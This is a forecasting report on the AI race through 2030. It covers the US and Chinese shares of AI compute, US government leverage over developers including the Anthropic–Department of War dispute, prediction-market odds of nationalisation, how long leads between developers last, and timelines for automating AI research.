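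At the start of 2026 China had 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100e, because Chinese hardware does less computing per watt. The two figures together show how much less. China supplied 5% of the computing power with 11.5% of the electricity, and everyone else supplied 95% with 88.5%:

(5 ÷ 11.5) ÷ (95 ÷ 88.5) ≈ 0.4

A gigawatt of Chinese compute therefore provided about as much computing power as 0.4 GW elsewhere. If the same ratio holds in 2031, China's 56 GW will be equivalent to about 23 GW elsewhere, and its share of the world's computing power will be about 7%. The table applies this ratio to the whole forecast.

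| Region in 2031 | Power, GW | Share of power | Share in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 68% | 75% |
| China | 56 | 15% | 7% |
| Europe | 21 | 6% | 6% |
| Rest of the world | 41 | 11% | 12% |

Patel independently gets the same ratio, estimating that 50 GW of mostly Chinese-made chips in 2029 would be worth about 20 GW of American ones. The ratio could change. If Chinese chips fell to a quarter of the efficiency of others, China's share in 2031 would be 4%, and if they caught up completely it would be 15%. The H100e column is a better guide than gigawatts to who could train and run the most AI. Europe 2031 emphasizes gigawatts mainly because it is written for policymakers, who have to plan electricity grids.

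### Chips that China makes, buys and smuggles

The gap between China and the United States was smaller in 2022, when China was adding 30% to 35% of the world's new AI compute and the United States 45% to 50%, according to Patel. By August 2026 the American share of new compute was about 70% and the Chinese share under 10%, measured in watts. Patel attributes the change partly to American export controls and partly to American investors' greater willingness to take risks on startups.

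Ownership figures show the same decline. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, and smuggling continued in 2025. But 5% of the world total is about a million H100 equivalents, so smugglers would have to bring in roughly ten times the 2024 estimate to double China's share.

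Patel thinks illicit supply plays a larger role. He says that in 2026 China still relied mostly on smuggled chips, on memory from Samsung, and on chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for customers who turned out to be acting for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If so, the official count understates what Chinese developers can use today, and better enforcement could hurt them badly until Chinese factories can replace those supplies.

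Those factories started from a low base. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have made up only about 3% of the compute the world added that year. Huawei still overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, because tighter American controls had halted Nvidia's official sales there. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export its more advanced H200 to China. China's future share of compute therefore depends partly on American trade policy, which has already changed direction more than once.

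Patel expects Chinese chip production to rise sharply from 2028, as the processor maker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT open new factories. He puts China's total at 30 GW or less in 2028. His other figures suggest much less, since China started 2026 with about 3.5 GW, and a tenth of what the world adds through 2028 would be only another 15 GW. Asked whether China could then add 50 GW in 2029 alone, Patel called that "completely reasonable", though some of the chips might come from abroad.

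If China added 50 GW, that would be about half of all the compute Patel expects the world to add that year. China would then have between 70 and 80 GW, more than Europe 2031 forecasts it will have in 2031. But after adjusting for chip quality, it would still have only 11% to 14% of the world's computing power.

Whether anything like this happens depends on how fast China learns to build its own chip-making machines, whether foreign machines stay under export control, and whether Congress passes the MATCH Act, a proposed law that would affect those controls. China also benefits from any delay in AI progress. Patel says China subsidises its chip industry more than all other countries combined, and he expects it to catch up if AI advances slowly enough.

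In the same interview, Dwarkesh inferred that the leading American developer might have more compute in 2028 than all of China in 2029 or even 2030, adjusted for quality. The comparison with 2029 follows from Patel's numbers, which give OpenAI and Anthropic nearly 40 GW each at the end of 2028 and China the equivalent of about 30 GW a year later. The comparison with 2030 is doubtful, since another 50 GW, before adjusting for quality, would bring China to the equivalent of about 50 GW. Patel added that all this assumes nobody slows the American developers down.

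### What Washington would have to command

The American government would have to control several companies at once to hold a majority of the world's compute. Taking over OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have given it the use of only about 11%. Taking over the companies that own the chips would give it more, but even Google, the largest owner, has a quarter of the world total, so the government would need at least three of the five hyperscalers. Concentration among companies would make this easier. If Patel is right that OpenAI and Anthropic will have most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, the government would need to control only those two.

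The other route is a general order to every data centre on American soil. No such order exists, but the government has narrower powers over AI companies. It can refuse to buy from a company, keep that company's products out of its contractors' work, restrict chip exports, and limit who may use a model. Patel says that Anthropic had to stop letting foreign employees use its Mythos model for a time, though his only source was the company. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders.

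Most of these powers let the government stop a company from using its chips in a particular way, but very few let it direct the chips, which means deciding how they are used instead. A government with only a veto could prevent a company from becoming dangerously powerful without becoming dangerously powerful itself.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) tried to make a leading developer change its terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the case.

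American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see how the department used Claude.

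On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred all defence contractors from doing business with the company, even non-military business.

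Hegseth's ban could have threatened Anthropic's compute. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic most of its chips, also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the military and one of their largest cloud customers. Losing the government contract mattered far less, because it was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the annualised revenue Anthropic was approaching in May. A government may therefore have more leverage over a developer through the companies that supply the developer's chips than through the government's own purchases.

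Government lawyers narrowed the ban in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to a law firm's account, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August the California court ruled against the government on most of the claims. It found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the designation broke the procurement law Hegseth had relied on. The court also noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier.

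A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a different law, an act of 2018. The judges voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse, a litigation database.

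By then the government had shown that it could do without Anthropic and could stop its contractors from using the company's products in military work. It had not persuaded or forced Anthropic to drop either restriction, and in this dispute it had not tried to direct the company's chips or research. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can use that law to force a developer to hand over a model on the government's terms.

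Hegseth could let Anthropic go because, as he told the company, the department "had many other vendors to choose from". If one developer had a long lead over the others, the government would have no good substitute and would be much more tempted to use compulsion. So the American government may be most likely to take over a company when that company is closest to gaining dangerous control of AI itself.

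### Public stakes and a national project

American politicians have also discussed public ownership of stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 Trump spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution", which put him on the same side as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a national fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Asked in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

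A 5% stake would give the government income but not the power to direct the companies. It might even make officials less willing to restrain them, because the public fund would lose money if the shares fell.

A government-led project would go much further. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports estimates from six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy of the chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first very advanced AI system, which the study calls AIR-10. The estimates assume that someone in the United States develops the system first and does so by 2035. Before giving them, the participants looked at how earlier technologies such as the computer and the atomic bomb had come about and discussed the question.

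The average answer was 34%. The experts were more inclined to expect a government project than the forecasters, at 40% against 28%, and the average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The participants also divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

- a consortium led by the government, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a nationalised company, 4%
- legal compulsion of a private company, 3%

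Only the last three, 11% in all, clearly give the government command over the developer. Under a consortium or a contract, the companies would keep their own staff and probably much of their bargaining power. The participants also thought a civilian department, such as the Department of Energy, was slightly more likely than not to run the project instead of the military or the intelligence agencies.

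### The odds that prediction markets give

Several forecasting platforms have estimated the chance of a government takeover of an AI company, but their questions cover different events. In late 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance. Kalshi, where traders bet real money, has a similar question with a later deadline. Its price was 37% in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), and 40% in June, according to Octagon AI. The highest estimate is from Manifold's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030* (2023), a play-money market with 39 participants.

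| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | US government takes control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% |
| Octagon AI, quoting Kalshi | US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% |
| Manifold | US nationalises a top AI developer | By 2030 | 65% |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | Government-led project builds the first AIR-10, if the US is first | By 2035 | 34% |

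The Manifold figure is hard to believe next to the others. Nationalising a top developer is one way of taking control of an AI company, so it ought to be less likely than taking control of any AI company by any means, and the extra year can hardly explain a gap of 25 points. The market has few participants, and they risk nothing of value. The same question was at only 42% in January 2025, when it appeared in a list of related questions beside Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. The wording also matters a lot, because that second market doesn't count a relationship like the one between the government and its military contractors as nationalisation.

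None of the deadlines is the end of 2032, but the forecasts can be adjusted to that date by assuming that the chance of a takeover is the same every year. The Metaculus figure would then imply about 7% a year, or 35% over the six years from December 2026 to the end of 2032. The Kalshi price would imply about 14% a year, or 58% over the same period. These are only rough guides, because the annual chance may well rise as AI becomes more powerful, or change with the next president.

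These forecasts also cover a much smaller event than a government gaining dangerous control of AI. As the Kalshi rule is worded, a temporary takeover of one small company, or of a single project, could count. To command a majority of the world's compute, a government would have to control several of the world's largest companies, or two developers that had grown far beyond their present share. The chance of that by the end of 2032 must be far lower than 35%, although none of these forecasts estimates it.

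### Chinese state control

AI 2027 expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026 and to make acquiring compute a very high priority. The forecasters wrote later that year that this does not seem to have happened. They admit that they are not experts on China and are relying on the absence of news, which is weak evidence about a secretive government. Still, a merger of several large companies would be hard to hide because thousands of employees would know about it.

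A complete merger would not have brought China near a majority. Chinese companies owned about one million H100e at the end of 2025, less than the 1.19 million that Anthropic alone was probably using. Even in Patel's fastest expansion scenario, a Chinese state that controlled every chip in the country in 2029 would have a smaller share of the world's computing power than Google owned in 2025.

However, consolidation could greatly affect the race between developers. Patel says the leading Chinese developers have only 100 to 200 megawatts of compute each, apart from ByteDance, which has significantly more. China had about 3,500 megawatts in total at the start of 2026. If the government gave half of that to one project, the project would have roughly nine to seventeen times as much compute as a typical leading Chinese developer. Other Chinese companies would then have fewer chips for running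 AI products.

The Chinese state can also steer the industry without merging companies. Its subsidies determine how many chip factories open, and they benefit every developer that buys the chips. This support increases national capacity but leaves rival companies in control of the models, so it doesn't make China a single actor.

### Will governments take over, or remain customers and regulators?

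The national security argument for a takeover is that if AI becomes decisive in war and intelligence, no government will want a private company to control it, and rivalry with China makes waiting seem dangerous. *Soft Nationalization* argues that the US government would gain control gradually, through new rules on security, exports and the release of models. Each rule would be modest, but together they could leave a company's managers with few decisions to make. Patel expects the next step to be limits on how developers use their best models internally.

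Dependence on AI strengthens the argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, but thinks the department must be able to make demands of a supplier on which its missions depend. This reasoning would apply more strongly to AI that ran logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber defence together, because removing it would take far longer than the 180 days the department allowed for removing Claude.

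However, governments can buy most of what they want from developers. Even while the Department of War was fighting Anthropic in court, the government was discussing work with the company on its new model, Mythos, in a range of sensitive settings. Competition between developers keeps the government supplied, and taking over a company could drive away the researchers who make it valuable. The atomic bomb is an imperfect precedent for government control of AI because it had no private customers and the government paid for all of it.

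Patel forecasts that capital spending on AI will slightly exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and pass $2 trillion in 2028. The American government already borrows about $2 trillion a year, so taking over the construction of data centres in 2028 would roughly double its borrowing. It could instead direct the companies and leave them to raise the money, but investors would be reluctant to fund companies they no longer controlled.

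The events of 2026 fit the second view better. The American government threatened compulsion but then chose exclusion, and a court struck down its broadest measures. Its ownership proposals involved minority stakes. The merger expected in China has not happened. But during this period several developers were similarly capable, and no government faced an emergency caused by AI. The case for expecting a takeover rests mostly on what governments would do if either condition changed, so the events of 2026 are weak evidence against it.

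## How far ahead the leading developer is, and how long leads last

No developer had a long lead in late 2026. The best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another, and the best Chinese models trailed them by roughly three to seven months, depending on the test. Since September 2024, rivals have typically needed about three and a half months to match a new record score. These figures cover only released models, so the leaders' unreleased models may be further ahead.

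### How to measure a lead

Analysts measure a lead by picking a score and counting the days between the leader first reaching it and the follower doing so. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and the gap measured to that date was 52 days.

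The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private.

The four-month and 8-point figures seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months.

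The mismatch arises mainly because scores jump when developers release new models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and the best released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, was 7.5 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the score gap to almost 11 points, while the time gap grew by only three days. The top score was also rising unusually fast that winter, at about 18 points a year, so each month of delay put a follower more points behind than usual.

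The time gap measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, while the score gap is a better guide to how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, matched the level American models had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But if Chinese progress stayed on trend, no Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it.

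### Open-weight and Chinese models

The best American open-weight model is much further behind the closed models than the best Chinese one is. On 3 December, Raschka estimated that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, or about six months, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. An American ban on Chinese open models would therefore roughly double the lag for anyone who wanted to run a model independently of the leading developers.

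The gap is also wider in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model there, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score on a cybersecurity version of the ECI as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The two leading closed models had reached 171 by October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a slightly smaller gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

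Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that set a record in that time was American. These figures cover both open-weight and closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, so they measure the national gap better than figures for open-weight models alone.

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the index. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag of open models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch AI found that the lag grew slightly, from three months and 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in May 2026. The two also disagree about DeepSeek V3, which by Epoch AI's scores was only about three and a half months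 behind when it came out. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, used another set of tests and found DeepSeek V3 about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

*Prediction*, a post by Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index to zero and forecast that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days for that date.

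### How often first place changes hands

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index passed from one company to another nine times. OpenAI held it for about 80% of that period, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. OpenAI then regained the record with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took it back on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, bringing the total to eleven changes in under three years. Some of these changes were too close to be certain. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and each score had a margin of error of about three points.

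A company can hold the record for months by repeatedly improving on its own models, even if rivals match each one quickly. The table therefore shows how long each record-setting model was out before another company released one that scored as high. It is calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Record model | Released | First rival model to match it | Lead in days |
|---|---|---|---|
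| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 161 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
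| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

The median lead is 104 days. The longest, 216 days for o3, partly reflects how leads are measured, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days. All of these leads were shorter than that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no rival matched for almost a year. The nearest rival isn't always American, since China's DeepSeek was the first company to match o1-mini.

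In October 2026 the three leading developers were very close. Mantell and Stewart report scores of 169 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google's 3-point deficit equals two to three months of progress at the usual rate, and was its smallest since February.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That put Anthropic 5 points, or about four months, ahead. The trend since 2024 would have predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's growing contribution to AI research as a possible reason for faster progress, but caution that this is a single data point.

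OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranks it first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks but finds it weak at software engineering. The previous generation had a similar split. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A lead in software engineering probably matters more than an overall lead for a forecast about automating AI research.

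### Why released models may understate a lead

Developers use their best models internally before selling them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in a different version, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it only to selected partners. The public first got an Anthropic model of similar ability in June, with Claude Fable 5, three and a half months after employees got access to Mythos Preview. Google's delay with Gemini 4 Argon was shorter, as the public got the model 13 days after partners did.

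Such delays can considerably change the size of a lead. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed that level on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos but 58 days after Anthropic's employees started using it. OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 Pro before its release, so Anthropic's real lead could have been anywhere from almost nothing to two months or more. If all the leaders hold their models back for the same length of time, the gaps between them stay the same and only outsiders fall further behind.

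Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. An American government institute published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so Z.ai matched that ability at most five and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos, or seven months after Anthropic's staff had it. Z.ai may also have used its model privately for some time, which would make the gap shorter.

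Benchmarks can hide a lead, because once the best models score close to 100%, a better model can't score much higher. Epoch AI's index reduces this problem by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability, then finding the level of ability that best predicts all of a model's scores. A small improvement on a very hard test can therefore count for more than a large one on an easy test. Kimi K3's measured lag varied widely by index. It was about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis' main index, three months on the one Raschka uses, and between four and five months on Epoch AI's.

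Followers may also do better on tests than in real work. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the nine public ones but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for one whose questions they have never seen. The comparison predates the latest models, but it suggests that public tests could understate the gap by several months.

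Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has traced such attempts to Chinese developers, though scaling01 notes that nobody knows how much they helped. Distillation improves a model's real ability as well as its scores, but the follower depends on the leader. If the leader stopped selling its best model, its rivals would have nothing new to copy, and its lead would probably grow.

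Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model its developer can run. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival is more powerful even if their models are equally good. This is one of scaling01's reasons for thinking the American lead is larger than it appears from the scores.

### How large leads could be by 2030

AI 2027 predicted that China's leading developer would be about six months behind its American rival by mid-2026. The forecasters later graded this as basically right. Epoch AI's index showed a gap of only four months, but they suspected the real gap was larger, because a four-month gap implied that China already had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which they doubted.

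China may have matched Mythos Preview by October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview, on the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka uses. The result came six and a half months after Mythos was announced, two months sooner than scaling01's central forecast for Moonshot. The evidence is not conclusive, because Artificial Analysis' indexes have tended to rate Chinese models more favorably than Epoch AI's have.

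Analysts who expect the gap to stay small or disappear argue that following is much easier than leading, because followers can see which methods work and learn from the leaders' models' answers. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought Kimi K3 could cut the American lead to "weeks". On Artificial Analysis' main index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones from the autumn of 2025. If that trend continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, the same method produced no date at which China would catch up.

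The case for a lasting lead rests on money and chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. It also predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage from training on their users' feedback, and that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" as the best closed models make more valuable tasks possible. China's shortage of compute makes it harder for its developers to catch up. scaling01 notes that several American developers are working on models of around ten trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3.

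Neither scaling01 nor Interconnects gives a figure for 2030, but scaling01's trend lines from July 2026 can be extended to that date. If the leader gains a points a year and the follower gains b, then after t years

lead in years = (starting gap + (a − b) × t) ÷ a

The table applies this from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. In it, China starts 8 points behind, which was the average gap for open models in early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI start level with each other.

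| Leader and follower | Points gained per year | Lead at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Moonshot | 14.3 and 13.8 | 8 months |
| Anthropic over Z.ai | 18.1 and 16.2 | 10 months |
| Anthropic over OpenAI | 18.1 and 14.3 | 10 months |
| Anthropic over Z.ai, counting Mythos Preview | 25 and 16.2 | 21 months |

The last row deserves little weight because it depends heavily on one estimated score for a single model. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also doubtful, because part of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up, and OpenAI has so far matched every record within months. If progress continues at its present pace, the best guess for 2030 seems to be that the United States will lead China by less than a year, and that the top American company will lead its American rivals by a few months.

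Judging by the past, a rival could close leads of that size. A lead of Aschenbrenner's "mere months" would be decisive only if AI progress became much faster, for example because AI had taken over AI research. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead equals about 5 points, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would equal 47 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2.

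## When AI research could be fully automated

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think AI will probably become able to do all the work of AI research in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August 2026, even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of a study of one company, Anthropic. A month before that study came out, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Several other forecasters expect full automation to take longer.

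### Which milestone the threshold requires

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of a leading developer's coding. The developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research. It matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
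- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further above the best humans than that. The gap is twice as large as the one between the best humans and the median professional.

AI research could be fully automated once there is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). An automated coder (AC) would not be enough, because people would still have to decide what to try next and what the results mean. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would be more capable than necessary, though it might follow a SAR within months.

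*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A company could reach that threshold while its human researchers still added something to the AI's work.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates how fast a leading developer's AI improves. Its main inputs are the developer's human researchers and the compute they use to train models and run experiments. From these it calculates "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, effective compute doubles.

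Automated research feeds back into this calculation. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding and later more of the research decisions. The software then improves faster, which raises effective compute again. But experiments need chips no matter how many AI researchers there are, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. After a SAR arrives, progress can keep accelerating without more chips only if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, and in others progress stops accelerating until the developer gets more compute.

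Each author chooses a range of values for the uncertain inputs, and the project runs the model many times with values from those ranges. Some ranges are based on data, but the project calls the rest "intuitive guesses". In August 2026 it began to account for the time a developer needs to train a new AI model before benefiting from better software, which made the fastest paths to superintelligence less likely.

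The forecast also requires an estimate of how capable an AI must be to count as an AC. This estimate is a weighted mixture of the results from three methods.

The oldest method extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until AI can handle tasks long enough to replace a programmer, but nobody knows how long that is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures length by how long the same programming tasks take people. Its test also has few tasks left that are hard enough for the best models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time, although the longest task in the test takes 30. For an 80% success rate, the length was about six hours.

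The length of the tasks AI can complete also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have even odds of completing programming tasks that take people years or decades, provided the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. It forecast 90% reliability only for tasks that take people hours or days.

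The second method uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index, the ECI, so the method starts with a guess at how much a developer would be earning when it reached AC and works out the date from that. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a developer sets aside for customers.

The forecasters give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They find it easier to estimate the uplift at AC than the task length or revenue.

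### The uplift calculation

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so uplift minus 1 measures the help itself, and the authors assume that this quantity grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, gave median estimates of 2 for the current uplift, 20 for the uplift at AC and five months for the doubling time. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in spring 2028. In the table, only one of these numbers changes at a time.

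| Case | Uplift now | Doubling time, months | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 | 20 | Spring 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2 | 3.5 | 20 | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic employees' estimate of current uplift | 4 | 5 | 20 | Autumn 2027 |
| Lowest result from METR's trial | 1.04 | 5 | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| Higher requirement for AC | 2 | 5 | 32 | Late summer 2028 |

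The requirement for AC matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays AC by less than four months. The present uplift matters more, and the evidence for it is poor. A follow-up to METR's randomised trial of how much time AI saves developers found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this method "now unreliable" and says the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

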